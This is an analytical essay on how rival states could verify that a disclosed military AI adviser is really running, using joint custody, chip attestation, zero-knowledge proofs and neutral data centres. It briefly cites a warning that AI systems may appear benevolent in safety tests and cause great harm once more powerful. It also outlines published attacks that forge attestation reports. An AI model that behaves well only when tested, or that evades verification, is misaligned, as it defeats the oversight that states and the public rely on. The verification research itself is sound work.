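# Neutrally hosted or jointly guarded hardware for running disclosed military AI

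## What is jointly guarded hardware for military AI, and why would rivals want it?

Jointly guarded hardware for military AI is a proposed way to verify that rival states are keeping an arms-control agreement. Two rivals would agree to keep the computers that run a military AI under physical watch, with inspectors, seals and cameras, or to leave them with a third party. The arrangement is meant only to confirm that the AI a state has disclosed is the one it is running. Without it, a state could show a rival exactly how its AI reaches decisions, and the rival's experts could study the program for a year, but they still could not tell whether that program or another was running in the operations centre.

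Verification is harder for software than for missiles. A replacement missile has to leave a factory and travel by road or rail, but an engineer can load a replacement program overnight without any change visible from orbit. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth concede in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that verification is difficult for any software-based military capability, though they think several methods could achieve it.

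### Two states and a hundred racks

Suppose two armed rivals, A and B, each use an AI model to advise their commanders on whether to escalate in a crisis, with officers still giving the orders. Each side has disclosed its model to the other. The disclosed models recommend a strike only under listed conditions, such as when two separate kinds of sensor report an attack under way. Each model runs on 100 racks of servers.

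Most of what A has disclosed is a very large file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. Here, the input is crisis reports and the output is a recommendation. Anyone who changes the weights can change the recommendation, even though the racks will draw about the same power and sound the same as before.

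The operator is the state whose forces use the model, and the verifier is the rival that wants to know that the disclosed model is the one running. A and B are each the operator of their own model and the verifier of the other's. Harack, Trager and colleagues call the operator the Prover in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and note that some agreements require each state to be both Prover and verifier. The host is the state on whose territory the hardware stands, and the custodian is whoever holds and guards it. One state may fill several of these roles. A's hardware could stand on A's territory with guards from both countries, or in a neutral data centre, which a neutral institution controls and both rivals inspect.

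### Why a promise needs a machine

The case for jointly guarded hardware comes from research on why wars happen. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war is costly, there is, under very broad conditions, a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave essentially two reasons why rational leaders miss such settlements. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Second, they face commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it.

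An example with invented numbers illustrates the commitment problem. Suppose the stakes between A and B are worth 100 points. In an ordinary war, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 points to destruction, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both sides therefore do better with any settlement that gives each more than 40. Now suppose that a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 65%. Striking first is then worth 65 − 10 = 55. No division of 100 points gives both sides 55, so at least one does better by attacking, even if both have signed an agreement, because a signature does not bind them. If each could bind itself not to strike by surprise, the value of fighting would drop back to 40, and both would gain because they could again find settlements that each prefers to war.

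Later work gave commitment problems still more weight. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that cannot be divided, which look like a separate cause of war, are also commitment problems. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes to states racing towards superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. An escalation adviser is less powerful than superintelligence, but it raises the same fear of being second.

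A disclosed model bears on both of Fearon's causes. B learns from the listed conditions what A would fight over, which is private information, and the conditions also amount to a promise about when A will hold back. But A has reasons to lie in either direction. It could disclose an aggressive model and run a cautious one, hoping to deter B by bluffing, or disclose a cautious model and run an aggressive one, hoping that B relaxes. B knows this and cannot tell whether A is honest, so it discounts the disclosure, which hurts A even when A is honest. The operator, and not only the verifier, might therefore want someone to monitor the hardware.

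### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out precisely what a trustworthy program would be worth. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so in a single round two rational players both defect and get 1 point each.

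In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched can earn at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and no court enforces an agreement. LaVictoire (2014) traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

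Comparing program texts literally is fragile, because a stray space in one program is enough to end cooperation. Oesterheld (2018) looked for a less fragile construction in *Robust program equilibrium*. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so that programs that behave alike are treated alike. This fragility matters less for A and B, because their models will never be copies of each other and don't need to be. The model A runs does have to match the model A disclosed, and B wants that comparison to be exact because even a small change to the weights could matter.

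The larger difficulty is that Tennenholtz's model assumes a shared computational device that simply runs the programs the players submit, whereas between states someone would have to guard that device. A chip could in principle send B a signed statement of what it is running (remote attestation), but B would have to trust the chip. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, because each feared that the other's spies would sneak something in. The essay also describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Jointly guarded hardware would use the same kind of on-site inspection to address the lack of a chip both sides trust.

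### Building the machine together

People discussing decision theory online had reached a similar idea by around 2009. They were asking how two AI systems could know each other's source code when either could hand over a false copy. One answer was for a system to prove that it runs a certain program by agreeing to be replaced. Both parties would watch a new machine being built and the agreed program being loaded onto it. The old system would then transfer everything it controls to the new one and shut down.

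A variant was called secure joint construction. The two parties bargain over a single program, build one machine to run it while each monitors the work, and both transfer their resources to that machine. One participant reduced the scheme to a small game. A construction service takes a string of code from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine running its code, and the prisoner's dilemma begins. In the proposed equilibrium, all players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has transferred and defects if anyone has not.

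A sceptic in the discussion asked who would go first, since whichever side hands over its resources early is exposed if the other does not follow. Someone replied that the program could include a safeguard. If A transfers its resources and B does not, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone, so A loses nothing by moving first. Others suggested handing over the resources visibly and gradually. The sceptic's deeper worry was that somebody must be able to observe that the transfer has happened and cannot be undone. The replies answered this less well.

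The construction half of this scheme carries over fairly well to states, since inspectors from A and B can both be present while technicians install the servers and load the weights. The transfer half does not carry over, because a government cannot hand over everything it has and switch itself off, as an AI in a thought experiment can. After installing an escalation adviser, the government still has its generals, telephones and missiles, and the adviser controls none of them.

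### A smaller thing to inspect

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, also from 2009, Carl Shulman asked how controlling very advanced software would differ from past control of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) were pessimistic about inspection, because AI research needs skilled people and computers rather than the rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment needed for bombs. To verify a limit on it, they wrote, states would have to accept extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout their territory. They added that a secret breach might make the violator strong enough to withstand any later punishment, which has not usually been true of violations of nuclear agreements.

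Their worry concerns the negative claim that nobody, anywhere in the country, is doing the forbidden thing. A is making a positive claim about 100 racks at a known location, so B can check it by knowing what is happening in one hall, without searching A's laboratories. This is the strongest practical reason for rivals to consider custody of a disclosed model when a general limit on military AI isn't achievable.

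Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons as very limited now and limited after the same five years, because such devices are mobile and their uses are secret. An escalation adviser falls between these two cases. Its hardware stays in one place, which makes the engineering easier, but few things a government owns are more sensitive.

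### What custody can and cannot show

If the guarding works, B learns that a particular program is running on a particular machine, but not whether A's forces follow its advice. A could keep a second model in another building, or its commanders could ignore the recommendation. To rule that out, B would have to trace how recommendations get from the machine to the people and systems that carry out a strike. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar check for a ban on AI control over certain functions. Inspectors would examine only selected subsystems, such as those governing the use of force, and confirm that no AI controls them. A and B would need something closer to the opposite, proof that the disclosed model's advice influences the decision. Inspecting equipment cannot establish this, because human officers decide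 whether to follow the advice.

Custody also cannot show that the inputs are true. The model recommends a strike when two kinds of sensor report an attack, and A supplies the sensor reports. A government that wanted war could feed the unaltered model false reports of an attack and then cite the resulting recommendation as justification.

Even if B knows which model is running, it may not understand what the model will do. A reader can see what Tennenholtz's programs do because they are only a few lines long, but a model's weights are a mass of numbers, so B will learn about the model mainly by testing it. Shulman and Armstrong warned that many decision algorithms could look benevolent in safety tests and do great harm once in a more powerful position. Seals on the racks would prevent changes to such a model but would not reveal the danger.

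An example with invented figures shows roughly what B gains. Let q be the chance that the running model is the disclosed one, r the chance that A's forces follow it, and t the chance that its inputs are true. If these are independent, the promise holds with probability q × r × t. Suppose B starts with q at 0.5, r at 0.6 and t at 0.9, which gives 0.27. Excellent guarding raises q to 0.99 and the product to about 0.53. This nearly doubles B's confidence, but better guarding cannot raise it above 0.54, because r and t are unchanged. Assuming independence is generous, because an operator that means to cheat will turn to the orders or the sensors once the racks are well guarded. Those routes increase the risk of exposure, since a secret second system needs staff and officers must know to disregard the official one, so more people could talk.

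Credible commitments may also worsen conflict by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Suppose A's model recommends a strike if B's ships enter a strait, and B's recommends one if A turns the ships back. Both sides have room to back down while they suspect a bluff, but less once they have proof that both models are running exactly as disclosed. Whether custody makes A and B safer therefore depends on the conditions under which each model recommends a strike, which A and B would have to settle before anyone seals the hardware.

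Some analysts reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. This objection is strongest against agreements that cap what a state may build. Custody of one disclosed model leaves A free to develop anything else, though A still gives up some secrecy and some freedom to change its mind.

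No such facility is publicly known to exist, and Harack and colleagues (2025) treated a mutually verified data centre as something states had yet to create. The closest thing to an institution that could run one is also only a proposal. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. The treaty would set up an executive council, made up at first of the United States and China, and a technical body to track and verify the use of chips. It would cover any cluster above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and a hundred racks of AI servers would far exceed that.

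## Why not rely on remote proofs?

A remote proof would let B check A's adviser without sending anyone into A's operations centre, so foreign inspectors would have no chance to see the racks, learn the building's layout or plant something. Coverage would also improve, because a chip can answer queries every minute, day and night, while inspectors are on site only part of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of checking rules on large-scale AI and found that security features inside the chips offer the most transparency and could eventually leave the smallest margins of error.

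The two main techniques are remote attestation, which relies on a secret key inside a chip, and zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics. Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip but take far more computing.

### How a chip signs for its software

Cloud companies offer remote attestation as part of confidential computing, which hides a customer's program and data from the company whose machine runs them. The processor encrypts the program's memory, creating a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version made by the American chip company AMD. If A ran its adviser this way, B would check it as follows.

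AMD sets tiny fuses in each chip at the factory. A small security processor on the chip derives a secret signing key from them, and AMD issues certificates that let anyone check that a signature was made with a genuine key. To trust such a signature, B has to assume that AMD built in no back door and kept its own root keys safe, and that nobody has since extracted this chip's key.

When A starts the adviser, the security processor measures the software by computing its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start, so if the weights arrive later, the measured software must hash them too and refuse any other file. Here B assumes that the security processor is running AMD's own code and that nobody has altered the memory since the measurement.

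B then sends a random number so that A cannot replay an old report. The security processor puts the number and the hash into a new report and signs it. B can trust the report only if the security processor alone can produce that signature.

Finally, B checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the hash with one it computed from the disclosed model. If both match, B concludes that the disclosed model is running, assuming the certificates are authentic and the chip is in A's racks.

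The design assumes that the software managing the machine is hostile, but that whoever physically holds the machine won't attack its chips. Asad and colleagues note that in a commercial cloud, one company usually controls the software and holds the machine. In A's operations centre, A, the party B suspects, would do both.

### What happens when someone opens the server

Within a few weeks in autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that break this trust. All three require someone to get inside the server and attach a small device to its memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, both defeated SGX, an Intel confidential-computing product. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's equivalent, and KU Leuven said the device cost less than 50 euros.

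Those results concerned an older generation of Intel servers. The third attack, TEE.fail, works on newer ones. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The Hacker News (2025) reports that equipment costing under $1,000 extracted keys from both Intel's and AMD's current products, including in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat the confidential computing on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and the attacker must also control the operating system, which A does on its own machines.

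With a stolen attestation key, A could sign a report naming the disclosed model while running a different model. B's check would pass because the signature would come from a genuine key.

The makers did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because physical attacks fall outside what the product protects against, and Intel took the same position on scope. Both companies have made some attacks harder. AMD, for example, added a start-up check to its firmware against an earlier memory attack. But the weakness follows from a commercial choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that makers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the protection fast, so customers must also trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand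 how the machines they trust are physically protected. Trusting the provider may be good enough for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company.

Researchers have since found more flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes one that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, which signs the reports. This time AMD issued fixes, although it still counted the attack as out of scope. Exploiting another flaw, in some of AMD's Zen 5 processors, requires only administrator rights. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says that fixes are out or on the way. A administers its own racks, so it would not need to open the case to exploit this flaw.

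Fixes protect B only against published flaws. The teams above told the makers what they had found. A state laboratory that found a similar flaw would have good reason to keep it secret, and the published attacks suggest that it would not need much money to look for one.

### Why nobody can inspect the finished chip

A better chip might resist these attacks, but it would take years. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that one of them, a meter built into the chip, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to be in enough of the world's chips.

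Even then, B would have no way to check the finished chip it received. A leading-edge chip packs tens of billions of transistors into dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all while leaving the chip intact. An examiner can photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and repeat down to the bottom. This destroys the chip, and it is unclear whether it would recover the full design. No one knows how to prove that two chips are identical either, so a clean result for one chip would not prove that another is clean.

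Testing a random sample of chips is likely to catch cheating only if it requires altering many of them. Suppose A's racks hold 5,000 chips, and B picks 50 at random and destroys them to inspect them. Assume, generously, that B would recognise any alteration it saw. If A's scheme requires 500 altered chips, B has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If it requires only one, B's chance falls to 50 in 5,000, or 1%.

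The states could instead use older, simpler chips, whose single layer and larger features examiners can reliably image, but these would run a modern model far more slowly. Or inspectors from both sides could watch the chips being designed and made, but that would expose the trade secrets of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, which adds to the problem. If A is the United States, B has to trust companies that answer to A's courts and perhaps to its intelligence agencies. If A is China, it has to run its escalation adviser on a rival's chips or find other chips that the rival will accept. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and say that states may have to replace insecure chips.

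### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip's maker. It shows that a particular model produced a particular output, while keeping secret whatever the prover wants to hide, such as the weights. A could compute the proof on any hardware, because a faulty or rigged machine would have practically no chance of producing one that passes.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how these proofs work. A first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that ties A to them. It then runs the model and writes out the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers, using tables for steps that are awkward to express as arithmetic. B sends random challenges that A can answer consistently only if the equations hold, so B does not have to repeat the calculation.

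Most of the work in a model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck halves the number of terms left to check in each round, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, A sends a short quadratic formula, and B picks a random point where A must justify the formula's value. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two points. If B chooses among two billion points, a false formula has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing a round, and real systems choose from far larger sets.

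Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. zkLLM, a prover from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 2,048-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one) through a model with 13 billion weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with the same prover, and just over 2 seconds for the check. The paper also proposes a scheme that takes milliseconds, but the scheme relies on an assumption about how well a checker can tell different computations apart, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

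The computation needed for remote proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Across the settings tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as inference. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. This hardly matters if A has disclosed the whole model. The greater drawback for a military is that each proof concerns a given prompt and answer, so B would see A's crisis reports.

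Solberg also describes FlashProve, a rival system from the AI company Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. It works in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof verifies only one token of the model's output.

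Making inference exact enough to prove can also change the model's answers. Ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds them, so the same model can give slightly different results on two runs. Sable therefore proves a version of the model rebuilt in whole numbers. On a standard body of text, the rebuilt model's first choice of next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A could avoid any dispute over the mismatch by disclosing and running the whole-number version, but it would then have a slightly worse adviser.

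A fiftyfold overhead would rule out proofs for a busy commercial chatbot, but perhaps not for an AI adviser that officers consult a few dozen times a day. A can also generate the proof after the answer, so nobody has to wait for it in a crisis. A harder problem is that A chooses which runs to prove. A could ask the disclosed model a harmless question, send B a valid proof of that run, and ask another model its real question. If the proof hides the question, as A would surely insist, B cannot tell whether the question was real.

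### What guards add, and what they cannot fix

Custody gives B some control over who has physical access to the machine, which the chipmakers leave to someone else. *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes from TEE.fail that no party with a motive to cheat should have that access, and recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the machine. Two rival states would have trouble finding a cloud provider that both consider neutral, but the same reasoning applies to any custodian they can agree on.

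Guards alone would not be enough. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts the key from their own machine and passes that machine off as one held by a trusted organisation. A could do this with a server bought on the open market, without going near the guarded racks. To prevent this, B would have to record the identity of every chip at installation and accept reports only from those chips. The custodian would also have to control the administrator accounts and the firmware, because the Zen 5 flaw showed that an attacker may not need to open the machine.

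With these precautions, guards and attestation make up for each other's weaknesses. The guards make it hard to steal a key, and the chips report between the guards' rounds. B could also re-run a sample of the computations on a second machine. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, which is the standard in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

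Custody begins only when the chips arrive, so none of this deals with a flaw built in at the factory. Cutting the racks off from outside networks would not reliably disable such a flaw either, because A writes the adviser's inputs and could hide the trigger in an ordinary crisis report. B could make the flaw harder to plant by picking the guarded hall's chips at random from a large commercial stock. A would then have to get much of the stock altered, and B would probably find an altered chip by destructively examining a sample. But if the flaw were part of the standard design, every chip in the sample would look the same, and B would have to recognise the flaw among tens of billions of transistors.

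## Who would hold the machine, and where?

Guards can protect the racks from A only if they do not answer to A alone, so the two rivals would have to agree on who employs them. They would also have to agree on whose territory the hall stands on, which is a separate choice. B's guards could protect a hall inside A, much as a government guards its own embassy on foreign soil. Harack and colleagues make this comparison and add that the host can still take such a site by force. Even without force, the host can restrict which people and equipment reach the building and monitor the signals that leave it. Each rival would therefore feel safer hosting the machine itself and less safe if the other hosted it.

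### Five arrangements

The least disruptive arrangement is to leave the racks in A's building and have inspectors from B live on site. A and B could instead jointly guard a separate building on A's territory, with two locks on the door so that neither can enter alone. They could move the racks to a neutral data centre that both inspect, or give a third state or an international body sole custody and accept its word about what is running. Or both sides could inspect the hardware once and seal it in a shipping container, which A would then take to a secret place.

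The table compares what each party could do to A's adviser, assuming the guards do their job. "Read" means seeing A's crisis reports and the model's answers, since A has already disclosed the model.

| Arrangement | Who can read? | Who can alter the model? | Who can stop the machine? | Who can seize the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own site with resident inspectors from B | A | A, at the risk that the inspectors notice | A | A already holds it |
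| Site on A's territory guarded by both | A | A and B together | A or B | A, by force |
| Neutral data centre | A, and anyone who defeats the security | A and B together | A, B, the institution or the host | The host |
| Sole custody by a third party | A and probably the custodian | The custodian | A, the custodian or the host | The custodian or the host |
| Sealed container in a secret place | A | A, at the risk that sensors report it | A | A already holds it |

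Any arrangement that prevents A from altering the model alone also lets someone else stop the machine. This is hard to avoid, because a guard who can keep A's engineers from replacing the program can also keep them from replacing a power supply. If A keeps the hardware, nobody else can switch off the model, but B cannot prevent tampering and can only hope to detect it.

Sole custody is the simplest arrangement to run but requires the most trust. The custodian could read A's crisis reports and sell them to B, or change the model and tell neither side. Joint inspection removes much of that power, which is why Harack and colleagues give both rivals physical control of their neutral centre through layered security checks. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. They also prefer a host not strongly aligned with either side, and they suggest building several centres in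 different countries to stop a host from demanding favours by threatening a shutdown.

Digital licences could divide control without moving the hardware. The racks would stand on A's territory but run only under a licence that needed renewing. If A issued the licences and B could see each one, A would keep full control of its adviser. If B issued them, B could switch the adviser off by refusing to renew. The states could also split the power to issue licences among several keyholders, for example A, B and three neutral states with one key each. If a licence needs all five keys, any keyholder can stop the adviser, and so can anyone who destroys a single key. If three keys are enough, A and two neutral states can keep the adviser running over B's objection, but the three neutral states could also license something that neither A nor B wants.

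### A neutral centre for checking records

A neutral data centre could run the adviser, but Harack and colleagues mainly propose using one to check records of what ran elsewhere. A would keep its adviser at home, in a hall that B had inspected and continued to monitor.

The check starts with a device at the boundary of A's hall that records everything going in or out, including the weights when A loads them. The device commits A to the record with a short fingerprint of each item, as in a zero-knowledge proof. If A's officers consult the adviser 30 times in a week, B receives fingerprints of the 30 questions and 30 answers but cannot read the questions or answers themselves.

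A then takes the full record to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that the record matches the fingerprints, run the 30 questions through the disclosed model and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. The centre tells both sides whether the answers match and deletes A's data. Both sides inspect the centre's hardware and the checking program beforehand, but B may keep some test questions secret so that A cannot prepare for them.

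With remote proofs, A can choose which runs to prove. The boundary device addresses this weakness by committing A to all traffic through the hall, so if A left out a question, there would be a fingerprint it could not account for. The check would not cover a second adviser in another building.

The boundary device also avoids much of the trouble with trusting advanced chips, because it doesn't have to run the model. The states could build it from older, simpler chips that both can inspect. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing such equipment might take as little as several months of focused effort, although they say the cost and difficulty of using it at scale are still unclear. Traffic between the AI chips inside a rack may be too heavy to record, so they suggest recording only what enters and leaves a group of racks. They cite calculations by Scher and Thiergart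 (2024) that inference needs very little outside bandwidth, which suggests that a fairly slow device could keep up.

The scheme works less well if the adviser can look things up. Harack and colleagues warn that outside tools such as the internet may create unsolvable verification problems, because a model could use them to send data out or bring instructions in. A would probably have to give its adviser a fixed package of reports for each question and cut it off from everything else.

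Some disputes might need human judgement, such as whether an ambiguous report met the listed conditions for a strike. A and B could let human assessors into the centre to read the disputed material and report only yes or no on each question. Harack and colleagues suggest that the signal could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside the building. Because the assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or major AI firm. In an extreme case, they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

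Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could build a checking centre without agreeing on a neutral host, by putting one room inside another. B would supply, guard and operate the computers in the inner room, so it could trust their results. A, or someone A trusts, would control the outer room, block radio signals with a large metal enclosure if necessary, and search everyone who leaves. A would also watch B's operators to confirm that their screens show only what they should. A guard could still take a bribe, but A already runs that risk in its own data centres. The design would suit checking much better than running the adviser, because running the adviser there would mean A's officers asking for advice from a computer that B operates.

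All these checks come after the event. If A swapped the model on the morning of a crisis, B would find out when A next had to account for its records, and by then A might already have acted on the replacement's advice. More frequent checks would shorten the delay, but B would be better protected if the adviser could run only on hardware that A could not alter alone.

### Running the adviser in the neutral centre

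Harack and colleagues call running AI in neutral data centres a much more ambitious use and claim four advantages for it. They discuss large-scale computing in general, and some of these advantages apply to a military adviser more than others do.

One advantage of a neutral centre is that the checking computers can stand next to the computers that run the model. The data never has to leave the building for a check, so the system is simpler and attackers have fewer ways in. But running A's adviser there would create a new exposure, because A's crisis reports would have to travel to the centre whenever an officer asked a question. A hall at home could keep those reports on A's own lines until the weekly check.

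A neutral centre should also be easier for B to trust than a hall that A runs, even if A tries hard to show that it is honest. This matters most for the adviser, because A could not secretly bring in its own engineers. Each side would still have to watch for the other bribing the staff.

The third advantage is lower cost, since a few large centres need fewer inspectors than many small ones. This would matter for a treaty covering a whole AI industry. A and B have only two advisers to guard, so they would save little, except perhaps by sharing one building and one set of guards.

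Finally, a state that places its computers abroad risks losing them if it leaves the agreement, which makes its promise more credible. Harack and colleagues suggest that both states move their computing to neutral territory gradually and at the same pace. A and B could first move a training copy of each adviser, then the working systems.

The main technical barrier is security. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to the security problems. They draw on a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained effort by the world's most capable attackers. The neutral centre would face at least two such attackers, and both would have inspectors inside the building.

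Letting both sides verify the centre makes it harder to secure, because each sensor or cable that carries evidence out could also leak secrets. Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would help, but the rivals would then need another way to confirm that its alarms were working and that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. An isolated centre is fairly practical for checking last week's records, which someone can deliver on a disk, but useless for running an AI adviser that officers need to consult from another country.

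Harack and colleagues expect that both sides might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory if someone attacked the centre. This would protect A's secrets if soldiers stormed the building. But if B could do this without A's consent, B could also destroy A's adviser just before starting a war. A would therefore want a working copy elsewhere, and B would then have to worry about which copy A was using.

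### Inspect once, then hide

A military may refuse to put an important computer at a location its rival knows. Harack and colleagues propose a containerised data centre for this case, but describe the idea as highly speculative.

Before A could hide the container, both sides would have to be satisfied about what was in it. Taking turns to inspect it does not work well, because whichever side last had the container to itself is under suspicion. If B takes it to its own laboratory, A will fear that B has planted a listening device. If A then takes it back to look for one, B will fear that A has changed the computers. Harack and colleagues propose a joint hardware verification facility, where engineers from both sides examine the equipment together and neither side is ever alone with it. Taking turns could work if the tests were quick and cheap and each side could detect the other's changes.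 A random process would then decide the order of the tests and how long they went on, so neither side could arrange to be last.

After the joint inspection, engineers would close the container and switch on its sensors. A would move it anywhere it liked and pass the sensor data to B through A's own network, which would hide the container's location from B. B would receive a continuous stream of signed messages showing that nobody had opened the container. If the messages stopped for longer than an agreed number of seconds, A would have to bring the container in for another inspection. Each sensor could use its own secret key, so A would have to defeat several sensors at once to open the container unnoticed.

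The sensor data might still reveal the location, for example through the timing of a distant tremor. Repairs are a more routine problem, because replacing a dead chip means returning to the joint facility. Suppose, for illustration, that A has 5,000 chips spread over several containers and 5% of the working chips fail each year. After two years, about 4,500 would still work. To still have 5,000 by then, A would have to seal in about 5,540 at the start. The spare chips would be expensive, but a military might well prefer buying them to bringing hidden equipment back to a known address every few weeks.

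A third difficulty is that a state may refuse to commit to a record of everything a military computer does, even if its rival sees only fingerprints. Harack and colleagues suggest that less specific data could still be useful. Under one agreement they sketch, both states would develop AI only in large data centres at known locations and use the hidden containers only for inference. The known centres would be easy to attack if either state left the agreement, but some of the containers would probably survive. Neither state could then expect to destroy all of the other's military AI in a surprise attack, so striking first would be less tempting.

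The sketch assumes that both states see development, rather than inference, as the main thing that shifts power between them. With an escalation adviser, B needs to know which model is answering, so evidence that a container is doing some kind of inference would not be enough. B would need either the full set of fingerprints or confidence that nobody could have changed the weights since the joint inspection.

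### Were these designs made for military systems?

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to regulate even very sensitive uses in detail. On these assumptions, they forecast that states could verify data-centre rules after five years of serious effort, which includes building a neutral centre and fitting recording equipment in the data centres it checks. They expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable without political will.

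Baker and colleagues consider how to verify larger AI work, which uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their examples of rules that states might want to check include military limits, but they caution that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. A's adviser would fall within their scope if it kept 5,000 chips busy all year, but it would be hard to find with most of their methods if engineers shrank it to run on a single rack.

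Baker and colleagues think that two of their six layers of verification might work even for small deployments: the chips' own security features and devices that tap the data passing between chips. Sensors that measure power use probably would not, because one rack's consumption could fall within the margin of error for a large data centre. The remaining layers are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These work best when a violation involves many people, and a single rack needs only a few. The methods are therefore better at showing that A has no second large data centre than at showing that it has no second adviser.

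Harack and colleagues also recommend that states keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. A could follow this advice by housing the adviser in a plain building some distance from the operations centre and linking the two by cable. That would be much easier before construction than after.

### How far practice has got

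Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei have let governments examine secret source code in tightly controlled rooms, which Harack and colleagues cite as a precedent for human assessors. But the companies were trying to reassure governments that might buy their products, and neither had to let a military rival watch the software being used.

For military AI, the work is still at the research stage. Baker and colleagues say engineers have yet to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and call for pilot programmes and for outside experts to try to break the designs. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some of that work could also help with custody, because the same sealed racks and recording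 devices could serve either purpose.

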